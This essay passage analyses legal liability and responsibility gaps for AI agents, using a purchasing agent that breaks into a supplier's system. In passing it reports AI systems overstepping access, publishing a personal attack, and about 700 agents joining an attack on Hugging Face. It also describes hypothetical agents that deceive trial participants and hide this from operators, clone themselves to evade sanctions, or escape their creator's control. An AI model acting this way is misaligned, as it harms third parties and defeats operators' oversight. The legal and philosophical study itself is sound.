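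Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, defended a rival approach based only on the risks the two parties to the lawsuit impose on each other and whether the defendant has an excuse. The firm's agent exposed the supplier to a risk of burglary that the supplier did not impose in return, so the supplier has a good claim, even if a second login check would have cost it little. The two approaches can therefore give different answers about who should pay even when everyone agrees on the facts.

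### Two precautions

Now suppose the supplier's security is already reasonable, so only the developer and the firm can do more. Each firm's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million break-in, an average loss of $1,000 a year. For $2 million, the developer can fix the model to halve the risk for every firm that uses it. A firm can have an employee approve each new login, which costs $400 a year in staff time and cuts that firm's risk by 60%. If the developer and the firm both take these steps, 20% of the firm's original risk remains.

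The table shows the average gain per firm over one year, after paying for the precautions.

| Loss per break-in | Firms using the agent | Fix alone | Approval step alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10,000 | $300 | $200 | $200 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | −$1,500 | $200 | −$1,600 |
| $10 million | 10,000 | $4,800 | $5,600 | $7,400 |

With 10,000 firms, the fix costs $200 per firm and saves $500. Having the firms approve logins as well would cost another $400 per firm and save only $300 more, so the fix alone is best. With 1,000 firms, the same fix costs $2,000 per firm, and it is cheaper for the firms to approve logins instead.

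Once the developer has about 6,700 customers, it replaces the firms as the cheapest cost avoider. It would be odd to say that blame for a break-in also shifts from the firms to the developer at that point.

In this example, whether a manager takes ordinary care also depends on what the developer has done. By Hand's formula, skipping the $400 approval step is careless if the developer has not fixed the model, because the step would save $600. If the developer has fixed it, the step would save only $300, and skipping it is sensible. The manager may not know whether the developer has fixed the model. Nobody knows the real figures for purchasing agents either, but the developer is better placed to estimate them because it can learn of break-ins at thousands of firms.

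### Making one party pay

When a break-in costs $10 million, taking both precautions gains $7,400 per firm, but a simple rule will not produce both. If the developer must pay for every break-in regardless of what the firm did, it will fix the model, but the firm has no reason to spend $400 on approvals, and the gain falls to $4,800. If the firm must always pay, it will approve logins, but the developer has no reason to fix the model unless its customers pay for the fix. Without the fix, the gain is $5,600.

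Splitting every loss equally would work in this case, because each precaution saves much more than twice its cost. It fails with 1,000 firms and a $1 million loss. The approval step then costs $400 and saves $600, but a firm that pays half of each loss saves only $300, so it will skip the step. The developer won't spend $2 million either. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that, in general, someone who bears a fixed fraction of a loss gets only that fraction of the benefit of preventing it.

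One solution is to make each party liable only if it was careless. A firm that expects the developer to fix the model then knows that skipping the approval step would make it the only careless party, owing the whole loss. In the $10 million case, skipping the step would save the firm $400 but expose it to an average loss of $5,000 a year. The developer reasons the same way, so both take care. However, the court has to know what each of them should have done, and if both took care, the supplier gets no compensation.

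Another solution is to make the developer pay for every break-in unless the firm skipped the approval step, in which case the firm pays. The firm then approves logins to avoid paying, and the developer faces an average bill of $4,000 per firm, which a $200 fix would halve. The supplier is compensated either way. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe this sort of defence against careless victims, and it may need to apply to the supplier too, because a supplier that always gets full compensation has little reason to protect its own system.

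### The risk that care leaves behind

Neither precaution removes all the risk, and who pays for the remaining losses affects whether firms use the agent. Suppose 1,000 firms use the agent and each approves its logins, which leaves an average loss of $400 a year per firm. One of these firms saves only $600 a year, before paying for approvals, by using the agent instead of buying by hand. If firms pay for losses only when careless, this firm spends $400 on approvals, keeps $200, and continues using the agent. Its suppliers lose $400, so together they are $200 worse off than if the firm had never used the agent. If the firm had to pay for every break-in, it would lose $200 a year by using the agent and would stop.

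Courts applying the negligence rule rarely reach this question. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI developers to bear more liability, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current American law, withholding a system from deployment does not count as a reasonable precaution.

Shavell (2024), an economist of law, argues that strict liability is most useful where an activity stays dangerous even when people are careful. He criticises American courts for limiting it to uncommon activities, since common ones can be just as dangerous. The courts would probably not apply it in the case of the purchasing agent, because such agents may soon be common and because the doctrine covers physical harm, whereas the supplier lost money.

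### Contracts with the seller

The firm can bargain with the developer that sells it the model, but not with a stranger who owns a website. If the law makes the firm pay for break-ins and the firm knows the risk, a fix would cut its yearly costs from $800 (approvals plus remaining losses) to $500, so it will pay up to $300 a year more for a fixed model. With 10,000 customers, the developer can provide the fix for $200 each.

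The developer can also pay firms to take precautions. If it must pay for the harm and has only 1,000 customers, it can offer a $500 discount to any firm that approves its agent's logins. Approving them costs the firm $400 and saves the developer $600, so each gains $100. The developer would still have to check that someone was reading the requests before approving them.

These bargains depend on firms knowing the risk. A manager who thinks the chance of a break-in is 1 in 100,000 expects to lose $10 a year, so she will not pay for a fix or bother with approvals. Schäfer and Schönenberger conclude that when buyers misjudge a product's risks, strict liability for the maker works better, because the price then includes the losses whether or not the buyer considers them. This is a strong reason to make developers pay for losses caused by agents sold to small firms. But a seller could undo the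 rule with a clause requiring the firm to reimburse it for any claim, and a manager who misjudges the risk will also misjudge how much the clause could cost.

### Cowen's case for sparing model makers

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen used cheapest-avoider reasoning to argue against placing heavy liability on the companies that make AI models. His column, first published by Bloomberg, is available from The Business Standard as *Who should be held liable for AI’s harms?*. He wrote that if robbers plan a bank raid by e-mail, no one holds the e-mail provider responsible, because it has no control over the robbery. But a zoo that leaves the lion's cage unlocked may well be liable, since it could easily have locked it. Cowen compared language models to e-mail, and to the books and maps that criminals also use. He thought that full liability for everything a model produced would probably bankrupt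 its maker, but accepted that partial or joint liability might make sense if a simple fix could stop some of the harm.

Cowen attributes the idea that the least-cost avoider should pay to the Coase theorem, but it comes from Calabresi and applies where the bargaining that Coase described breaks down. The more serious problem for his argument is that AI has changed since 2023, when he was writing about models that answered questions. A person usually had to act on the answer before anyone got hurt, whereas a purchasing agent deals with the supplier directly. Its developer is more like the zoo than the e-mail provider, at least if it could have restricted the agent's logins cheaply. If the developer has 10,000 customers and the fix costs $2 million, it should pay under Cowen's own test.

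His argument remains convincing when a person uses a model to do harm on purpose, because that person could have avoided the harm simply by choosing not to cause it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to empty someone else's crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay, a result Ramakrishnan considers implausible.

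Even users who mean no harm can sometimes prevent it more easily than the developer or deployer. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, submit code and blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer might still be mainly liable if the agent could publish harmful claims about people without anyone's approval. But reading the post would have taken a couple of minutes, so the operator could probably have prevented this harm most easily.

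The woman who wanted concert tickets, by contrast, could not realistically have checked every step, but the company that sold her the agent could have limited how many accounts the agent opened on one site. The user should usually pay for harm caused by what she asked the agent to do, and the company for harm caused by what the agent did by default.

### The case for making developers pay

Weil argues for strict liability for the companies that build the most capable models. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who have to pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the economic argument that developers take too many risks because outsiders bear the cost. Strict liability would correct this without requiring courts to decide what reasonable care means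 in a very technical field. It would also reward developers for discovering new precautions, whereas negligence only requires them to adopt established ones.

Two model bills published in July 2026 follow similar reasoning. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that the developers best placed to prevent harm face the least accountability, and proposes holding them to ordinary product liability. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced models when those models cause catastrophes. The text of that bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), gives a reason that has little to do with who can prevent the harm, which is that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure so large a loss. A $1 million break-in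 would not count as a catastrophe in this sense.

The product liability bill relies on a claim that is only partly true of agents, because the firm that deploys an agent decides what it can access. In the example of 1,000 customers, the firms can prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer can.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence against Weil and others, mainly by arguing that general-purpose models benefit many people who never pay for them. A developer that bears every loss but earns only part of the benefit may hold back useful capabilities. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan's argument is weak for the purchasing agent, because the firm that pays for it gets most of the benefit. It is stronger for a model that finds security flaws in widely used software, because a subsidy would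 have to cover benefits spread across millions of people.

Ramakrishnan admits that existing negligence law has what he calls a "remedial black-hole". If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may get nothing, because developers usually have no duty to protect people from purely financial loss. He would have courts create a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them, including the break-in. He would also let the supplier take its case to a jury with no evidence of carelessness beyond the break-in itself. These changes would help the supplier find out what the developer did, but the supplier would still bear the loss if the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

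Small developers have a further objection to strict liability. In 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and disadvantage smaller companies. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered that the federal moratorium on state AI rules that Frazier favoured would leave a regulatory vacuum. The worked example partly supports Frazier. A developer with 1,000 customers can't afford the fix, and if it had to pay for every break-in, it would need to charge each customer about $1,000 a year more, or somewhat less if customers approved logins. But if no one would buy the agent at that price, it costs other people more than it is worth to its buyers.

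### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay the claims. Suppose the developer with 10,000 customers is a young company with $3 million. Without the fix, it should expect about ten break-ins a year and $10 million in claims. The fix would reduce that to about five break-ins and $5 million. Under strict liability the company would almost certainly fail either way, so it has no reason to spend $2 million on the fix.

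Negligence gives this company a better reason to be careful. If it fixes the model, it owes nothing and keeps $1 million, but if it doesn't, it loses all $3 million. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that under negligence a penalty only has to be large enough to make care worthwhile, whereas under strict liability anything less than full payment weakens the incentive. So an argument for strict liability that works for Google may fail for a start-up, unless someone makes sure the start-up can pay.

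People also escape paying when their victims do not sue. The buyers whom the phone agent locked out of the ticket site might have lost $50 each, and few would sue over that. Economists suggest raising damages to make up for the missing lawsuits, so that if only one victim in fifty sues, the court awards her fifty times her loss.

Weil extends this idea to disasters that no company could pay for. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures 100 people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. Each person suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the 100 people as punitive damages, $20 million each, so that the company also pays for the risk it took.

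Under his figures, the company would still pay too little. It pays the $2 billion only if a smaller failure like the drug trial happens, comes to light and reaches a court. If that happened in one such deployment in ten, the punitive damages would have to be ten times as large to match the risk. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if serious dangers come without early warning. He also acknowledges that American law normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and that courts hesitate to award many times the actual loss. In the purchasing agent's case, it is more practical to make sure that whoever owes the $1 million can pay it.

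### Insurance and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance does this and also affects how careful the developer is. An insurer that knew the risk would have to charge the young company about $10 million a year to cover its customers' agents, or about $5 million if the company fixed the model. The fix would cost $2 million and save $5 million in premiums. If the company could afford neither premium, it could not sell the agent, which Weil regards as the system working properly.

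Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, offers insurance as an alternative to a proposal that developers hire licensed private auditors. He objects that developers would choose lenient auditors, as issuers of securities shopped for lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. His best example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment.

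Insurance creates moral hazard, because people who are fully covered have less reason to take care. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer or by making cover depend on precautions, such as asking before each new login. Insurance also cannot replace liability, because a company that owes nothing for a break-in has no liability to insure. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) criticised a draft Californian policy report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

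The premium is hard to set when many agents run on the same model. The example assumed that break-ins happen independently, about ten a year. A single faulty update might instead cause 2,000 in one night, at a cost of $2 billion. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a panel in Washington in October 2026 warned that different companies' systems may share similar weaknesses and that the technology changes too quickly to price easily. Weil replies to the second point that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of losses, and that they charge more when they are unsure.

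The panel also discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. The Act requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability, so the public bears any loss above the limit. If one reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others must also contribute.

Weil rejects this arrangement's limit on liability but adopts its sharing of losses among companies. In 2024 he argued that a limit would leave AI developers with no reason to avoid the worst disasters, and that engineers know how to make reactors safe but not highly capable AI. In 2026 he proposed that all the leading developers share any catastrophic loss that the company responsible cannot pay. This would make more money available to victims and give each developer an interest in how careful its rivals are, though one company has few ways to inspect another's models,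 and a careful company would end up paying for a careless one. Beyond that, Weil would have the government share the cost, as it does for terrorist attacks. He accepts that no private insurance could cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which he says cost the United States about $16 trillion, and that premiums will not reflect such risks, since an insurer can't lose more than it has.

A $1 million break-in does not require anything so elaborate. Insurers already cover some losses from chatbot errors and AI-related security failures, so a purchasing agent looks like an ordinary commercial risk, though an unfamiliar one.

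### A bill without a culprit

If lawmakers adopt the best of these arrangements for the $1 million case, the developer will fix the model, carry insurance and pay for every break-in. Among 10,000 firms there will still be about five break-ins a year, and the developer's insurer will pay each supplier its $1 million, even though the developer took every precaution worth taking. The arrangement closes the gap in liability and prevents about half of the harm. It does not make anyone blameworthy for the remaining break-ins, because the developer is charged for being well placed to reduce the risk, not for doing wrong.

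Comparing costs helps identify some of the people who are to blame. If the developer knew that a $200 precaution would save $500 and skipped it to increase its profits, the supplier has good reason to resent it. But not everyone who fails Hand's test deserves resentment. A developer that delays the fix for a year because it miscounted its customers is careless by Hand's formula, but it made an arithmetic mistake, and it would be strange to blame it as we would blame a burglar.

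Strict liability could even leave the supplier knowing less than a negligence case would. In a negligence case, the developer has to defend how it tested the agent and why it thought the remaining risk acceptable. Under strict liability, the court mainly needs to know that the agent caused the loss and how large the loss was, so an insurer could settle the claim within a week without anyone explaining why the agent went into the price system. Kiener would say that the developer still owed the supplier an answer. To make sure the supplier gets one, lawmakers would have to impose a separate duty on the developer to hand over the agent's records, even after paying in full.

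## What changes as agents become more capable

The agent's records help the supplier only if someone can tell from them who decided what. That becomes harder when an agent works for days or passes parts of its task to other agents, but other improvements in capability make it easier to hold people responsible.

### Competence and supervision

Today an agent might break into another company's price system because it takes "cut purchasing costs by 10%" too literally. A more capable agent would read the instruction as a sensible buyer would, so break-ins caused by misunderstanding should become rarer. It would also more reliably follow the manager's one-sentence ban on entering other companies' systems.

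As agents get better at following rules, any break-in that still happens is harder to blame on the person who relied on the agent. She was careless if she relied on one that often ignored rules, but if it had followed every rule for two years and then broke one, it is hard to say what she should have done differently.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) is more hopeful. Following Nyholm, it argues that many supposed gaps close once we see that people and machines act together, and that developers then share responsibility with users, since both supervise the agent. Describing people and machines as acting together becomes more natural as agents improve. Still, the manager and her agent share only the project of buying paper, and a partner in one project is not automatically responsible for a crime the other commits along the way.

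Agents become harder to oversee as they work faster and for longer. An agent that takes a step every two seconds for eight hours takes 14,400 steps, and a person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need a 40-hour week. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) say deployers struggle to oversee every agent, and fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to switch them off.

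Nobody can fairly blame the manager for not noticing step 9,412. But she knew when she let the agent run that she could not watch it, so the question becomes whether she can be blamed for letting it run. She could still have required approval for the few irreversible steps. One practitioner insisted on this for any agent that changes the settings on machinery.

### Rarer errors and wider access

Suppose agents break into 100 suppliers' systems a year, 80 times through flaws that a careful company should have caught and 20 times in ways no one could have foreseen. A new model eliminates 70 of the avoidable break-ins and 10 of the unforeseeable ones, leaving 10 of each. The number of suppliers with no one to blame has halved, but their share of all victims has risen from 20% to 50%.

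Whether this is an improvement depends on why one objects to responsibility gaps. The suppliers are clearly better off. But Sparrow objected to weapons that typically cause deaths for which no one is responsible, and by that standard the more capable model is worse.

When an agent rarely errs, there is also less evidence that it is dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests a law for runaway agents modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the harm it does, even if he was not at fault. But it concedes that if agents misbehave only occasionally and at random, a user could hardly know that hers was dangerous. An agent that does its job properly 99,999 times in 100,000 does not obviously belong to a dangerous class in the way that even a gentle tiger does.

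Giving agents wider access shifts responsibility back towards people. An agent allowed to change a company's records as well as read them can permanently delete a database. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 in 1,000 a year but the loss rises from $1 million to $50 million, the average yearly loss rises from $1,000 to $50,000. Precautions that once seemed excessive then become ordinary care, and a manager who skips them is easier to blame. A partial gap in Da Silva's sense remains when a small slip leads to an enormous loss.

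### Agents that instruct other agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a phone app in 2030 that offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. When the owner accepts, an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. An unidentified AI agent approved the connection, nobody admits to running it, and the small agents no longer exist.

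Arbel and colleagues call tying each act to a person "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They add that everyone who makes or uses agents has a reason to keep them hard to trace. According to *Agents of Chaos*, today's agents lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication that accountability would need. A government can still decide who is legally responsible. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that under Singapore's framework of January 2026, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That settles liability, but a victim still has to find out which organisation to sue.

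Everyone in an army's chain of command can refuse an order or later explain why they obeyed it, but a long chain of AI agents may have no such person between the first instruction and the harm.

Jiang and Naumov (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that a person's responsibility can depend on when they act. They count someone as responsible for an outcome only if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, Ann, Bob and Charles must send a man and a woman in matching colours to a dance competition. If the three dress without consulting one another and turn up in red, white and blue, the organisers disqualify them, but no one is responsible because no one could have guaranteed a match. If Bob and Charles dress first and Ann sees their choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is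 responsible if the team is disqualified.

This suggests giving a person the last word on any risky step and showing them what the agents have already chosen. But the last person to decide cannot always prevent the harm. In many American states, a condemned prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support clemency. If both would refuse, neither could have saved him alone, whatever order they decide in. Similarly, when two firms' agents each leak the same confidential prices, neither firm could have prevented the harm alone, and the same was true of the two officers who each sent a drone to one village.

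### The accountability theorem

A more ambitious piece of mathematics comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. They claim to prove that once agents are independent enough, no one can share out responsibility for certain outcomes in an acceptable way. They lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility among the members of a system, who may be people or machines:

1. Attributability: a member bears a share only if its action affected the chance of the outcome.
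2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share is no larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given its action and what it could know.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member bears more than a negligible share.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only to systems with a feedback loop that contains both humans and machines. If the manager approves some purchases and the agent adjusts its next proposals in response, the two form a loop. If officials only review what an agent produces and it never adapts to their reviews, there is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however independent the agent is.

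Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72. When several agents are involved, Tibebu and Shemtaga use the lowest autonomy among them, called A.

The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect, so by attributability only they can share responsibility for it. To foresee it, each member would have to predict an independent agent's behaviour, and even the agent would have to predict how others will respond to it, so no one can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, no one's share can exceed 1 − A. If C is the smallest loop containing both humans and machines, and |C| is the number of its members, the shares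 add up to at most |C| × (1 − A). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/|C|.

| Members of the smallest mixed loop | Threshold | Responsibility left over when A is 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.9 | None |

A larger loop tolerates more autonomy because it has more members to bear shares of responsibility. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the formula is clear.) People who worry about the problem of many hands should find this odd, since here adding members helps to prevent a responsibility gap.

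To check their work, Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 imaginary systems with random autonomy levels and links. Every system with a mixed loop had responsibility left over if it scored above its threshold, and none did if it scored below. They note that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether real systems fit it. They also invented the figures in their worked examples, such as those for a trading system with ten people and eight agents, which scores 0.621, just under its threshold of 0.667. Nobody has yet measured a real purchasing agent this way.

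### What the axioms assume

The foreseeability bound is the easiest axiom to reject. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and fires, killing her. The chance of this was one in six, so the axiom implies that he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility for her death, which hardly anyone would accept. Nobody would bear the other five sixths, even though the case involves no machine and no loop.

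The axioms can therefore clash over any unlikely harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but they assume that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. For a break-in that happens once in 1,000 jobs, those chances probably add up to less. Ordinary judgments about foreseeability depend instead on whether a person should have taken the risk seriously, and a 2% chance of bombing prisoners is more than enough.

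Strict liability removes the bound. A firm that blasts with dynamite owes the whole loss, however unlikely the accident was. If the law made the developer pay for every break-in, its share would be 100%, which satisfies non-vacuity and completeness. The developer also affected what the agent did by training it. The proof, though, assumes that no one outside the loop can affect the outcome. A developer that can change an agent overnight can do so, and the theorem must therefore either count the developer as a member or exclude such cases.

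Another problem is that the theorem lets machines bear shares of responsibility. If the manager and her agent form a loop of two and A is 0.72, each can bear at most 28%. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow that a machine cannot be responsible will reject the agent's 28%, which leaves 72% unassigned. On that view, a lone supervisor can never bear full responsibility once her agent has any autonomy, so the threshold of 0.5 is irrelevant.

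Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed sum, a view that Oimann and many other philosophers reject. Jiang and Naumov borrow the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both factories pollute it. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so each is responsible, and it would be strange to call either one only half responsible because the other also polluted. Courts sometimes reason similarly under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a reason to insist that the shares reach 100%, but if two defendants are each liable for the whole loss, their shares add up to 200%.

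They accept that the contradiction disappears if a group can bear responsibility as a whole, as in some Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. A more modest claim survives, which is that a supervisor becomes worse at predicting the result when an agent acts on information she doesn't have and adapts to her reactions. Inspection afterwards does not change what she could have predicted. Matthias made much the same point about lifts.

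### Agents with no owner

Every loop in the theorem contains a person, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers agents with no person in the loop, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. Even an agent that was never a criminal's tool could end up doing harm. People might come to trust it to settle some kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner is gone, until a change in the agent or the world around it makes it harmful.

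Lawmakers could require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that this is not enough, because sponsors can die, disappear or claim that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. It proposes letting courts act against the agent itself, as they do with ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship and, if no one defends it, sell it to pay the claim.

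Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) interpret such cases differently in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*. In the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, nobody supposed that the casks had done wrong. The procedure lets a court deal with property whose owner is unknown or out of reach. By the same reasoning, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money and pay the supplier even if no human or machine was responsible for the break-in.

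A ship also cannot copy itself, but an agent might. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* acknowledges that an agent under sanction might clone itself and obtain new credentials, as dishonest directors escape a company's debts by closing it and opening another. Its remedies include registering agents, requiring a deposit that the agent would forfeit, and having the companies that supply the underlying models refuse service to unregistered agents. Refusing service would do little about an agent that runs an open-source model on a machine it rents itself.

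*The Agent Economy* (2026) compares compensation from a human sponsor, compulsory insurance and a deposit put up by the agent itself. It proposes starting with sponsors and gradually relying more on insurance and deposits, partly because sponsors would keep their agents under tight control. But the supplier would probably see that control as an advantage.

An agent with no owner still had a maker. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) imagines an "Orphan AI" that sets up its own company and so escapes the control of its creator, "Parent". The article notes that strict liability could still require Parent to pay, even if Parent had no way to foresee or prevent the escape. If Parent did foresee it, Parent could also be to blame. Someone who builds an agent to pay for itself and gives it no end date has left it running on purpose. If the builder dies, he may still have been to blame, but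 no one is left to answer the supplier or pay it. So the most common gap here may be in answerability, which was the easiest kind of responsibility to assign in the other cases.

### Holding the agent responsible

If no one else can be held responsible for what an agent does, perhaps the agent itself should be. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) builds on the idea that a company can be responsible for its actions, over and above the responsibility of its members. He thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI system is likewise an agent distinct from its makers, and like Sparrow, he compares the makers to the parents of an adult. In his view, people are responsible for what the system does only if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it, and even then they may bear less responsibility than a human wrongdoer would.

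List does not conclude that the machine must bear whatever responsibility people do not. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which few people are responsible, and no one infers that the hurricane is responsible. He argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgment, has the information it needs to judge, and controls its choices. He says well-run companies can meet these conditions because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can argue with them. The table applies his conditions to four cases.

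| | Judges right and wrong, and acts on it | Has the information | Controls its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police dog | No | Rarely | To a degree |
| Purchasing agent | Sometimes | Often | Disputed |
| Well-run company | Yes, if List is right | Usually | Yes |
| Human buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry "Sometimes" is based on the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents refused on ethical grounds to join in and about 700 others attacked. An agent that attacked may be persuaded that the break-in was wrong, but it may still do the same again. The last column is disputed because the agent got its aims from training. Upbringing shapes people too, but training can involve adjusting an agent's motives until it passes a test, which parents don't do with a child.

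The comparison with companies has weak points. List himself notes that a company consists of people, whereas people only create an AI system. When a court fines a company, its managers feel the loss and can change how it works, but a fine on an AI agent may not affect anyone who cares about losing the money. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) observes that philosophers still dispute whether groups can be morally responsible at all, so List is using one contested idea to explain another. Being an agent is also not enough to make an AI system responsible. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems already count as agents under the definition List developed with Pettit, whose standard example is a simple robot.

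Arbel and colleagues have a practical reason for holding agents liable, which does not depend on blame. If a shop worker commits a murder, the law punishes the worker as well as, or instead of, the employer, because the worker knew the plan and could most easily have dropped it. An agent that makes thousands of decisions nobody reviews is in a similar position. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents, which can hold money, make contracts and be sued. An agent would need the company's digital certificate to act for it. Since agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, the agents in charge would avoid crimes that cost the company its funds, and would give the certificate only to agents that shared their aims.

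This answers Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer, because a fine can deter something that only has goals. It also makes copying less useful, since a clone has no claim to the money. But it assumes that agents keep steady goals and care about next year's funds, and today's agents may not. An A-corp with $3,000 would have little to lose from a $1 million break-in. Its human owners might also use it to avoid liability, although Arbel and colleagues say the owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. Even if the scheme works, it would not show that an agent deserves blame for a break-in.

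### The middle range

An agent is in the middle range when it acts too independently for its acts to count as the deployer's, but is not yet fit to be blamed for them. Robillard's dilemma excludes such agents because he treats anything that is not a moral agent as a tool.

A better argument against the middle range is that I remain responsible for an act unless someone who can answer for it takes it over. If I hire a competent buyer and he commits a burglary, he is responsible for it. But if my dog bites a stranger, the dog's decision to bite doesn't reduce my responsibility, however spontaneous it was. On this view, a manager is responsible for everything her agent does until it can take responsibility itself, and greater intelligence alone doesn't change that.

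This assumes that when one person isn't responsible, someone else must be. But the man whose light switch set off an explosion has a complete excuse although no one else is to blame. The manager's excuse likewise depends on what she could foresee and prevent, and a more independent agent can reduce both without becoming responsible for anything. The dog owner has a weaker excuse because people have known for thousands of years what dogs do. So the middle range is real, at least for blame. The argument from the dog is stronger for answerability, because the manager can still explain why she put the agent to work, however independent it is.

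The range may also be wide. Companies sell agents on their ability to plan, work unattended and use many tools, all of which make them more independent. Customers have less demand for the steady moral judgment that List requires, and none for the capacity to suffer that Sparrow requires. Of the changes described earlier, only better understanding of instructions brings an agent closer to being fit for blame, and an agent can understand a rule without caring whether it breaks it.

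A similar gap can arise with teenagers. Parents answer for less each year and the child for more, so when a fifteen-year-old wrecks a neighbour's car, both may be partly excused. Societies manage this through supervision, insurance and learner's permits, and the stage lasts only a few years. Agents may not outgrow it, because the next model may be far more independent but no better at judging right and wrong.

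List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes uses only if engineers have made them capable of moral judgment or someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that an agreement to take on liability fills a responsibility gap only where there is an independent reason to hold that party responsible. The first objection seems right for a purchasing agent, which a firm can test for break-ins without settling whether it is capable of moral judgment. The second matters less to the supplier, who can be paid by whoever agreed to take on the liability.

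An agent's place in the range depends on its job as well as its abilities. If the manager only lets a very capable agent choose between two approved catalogues, she can foresee nearly everything it might do, and its choices are effectively hers. If she gives the same agent a browser, a budget and a month to work on its own, its choices are no longer hers in that way.
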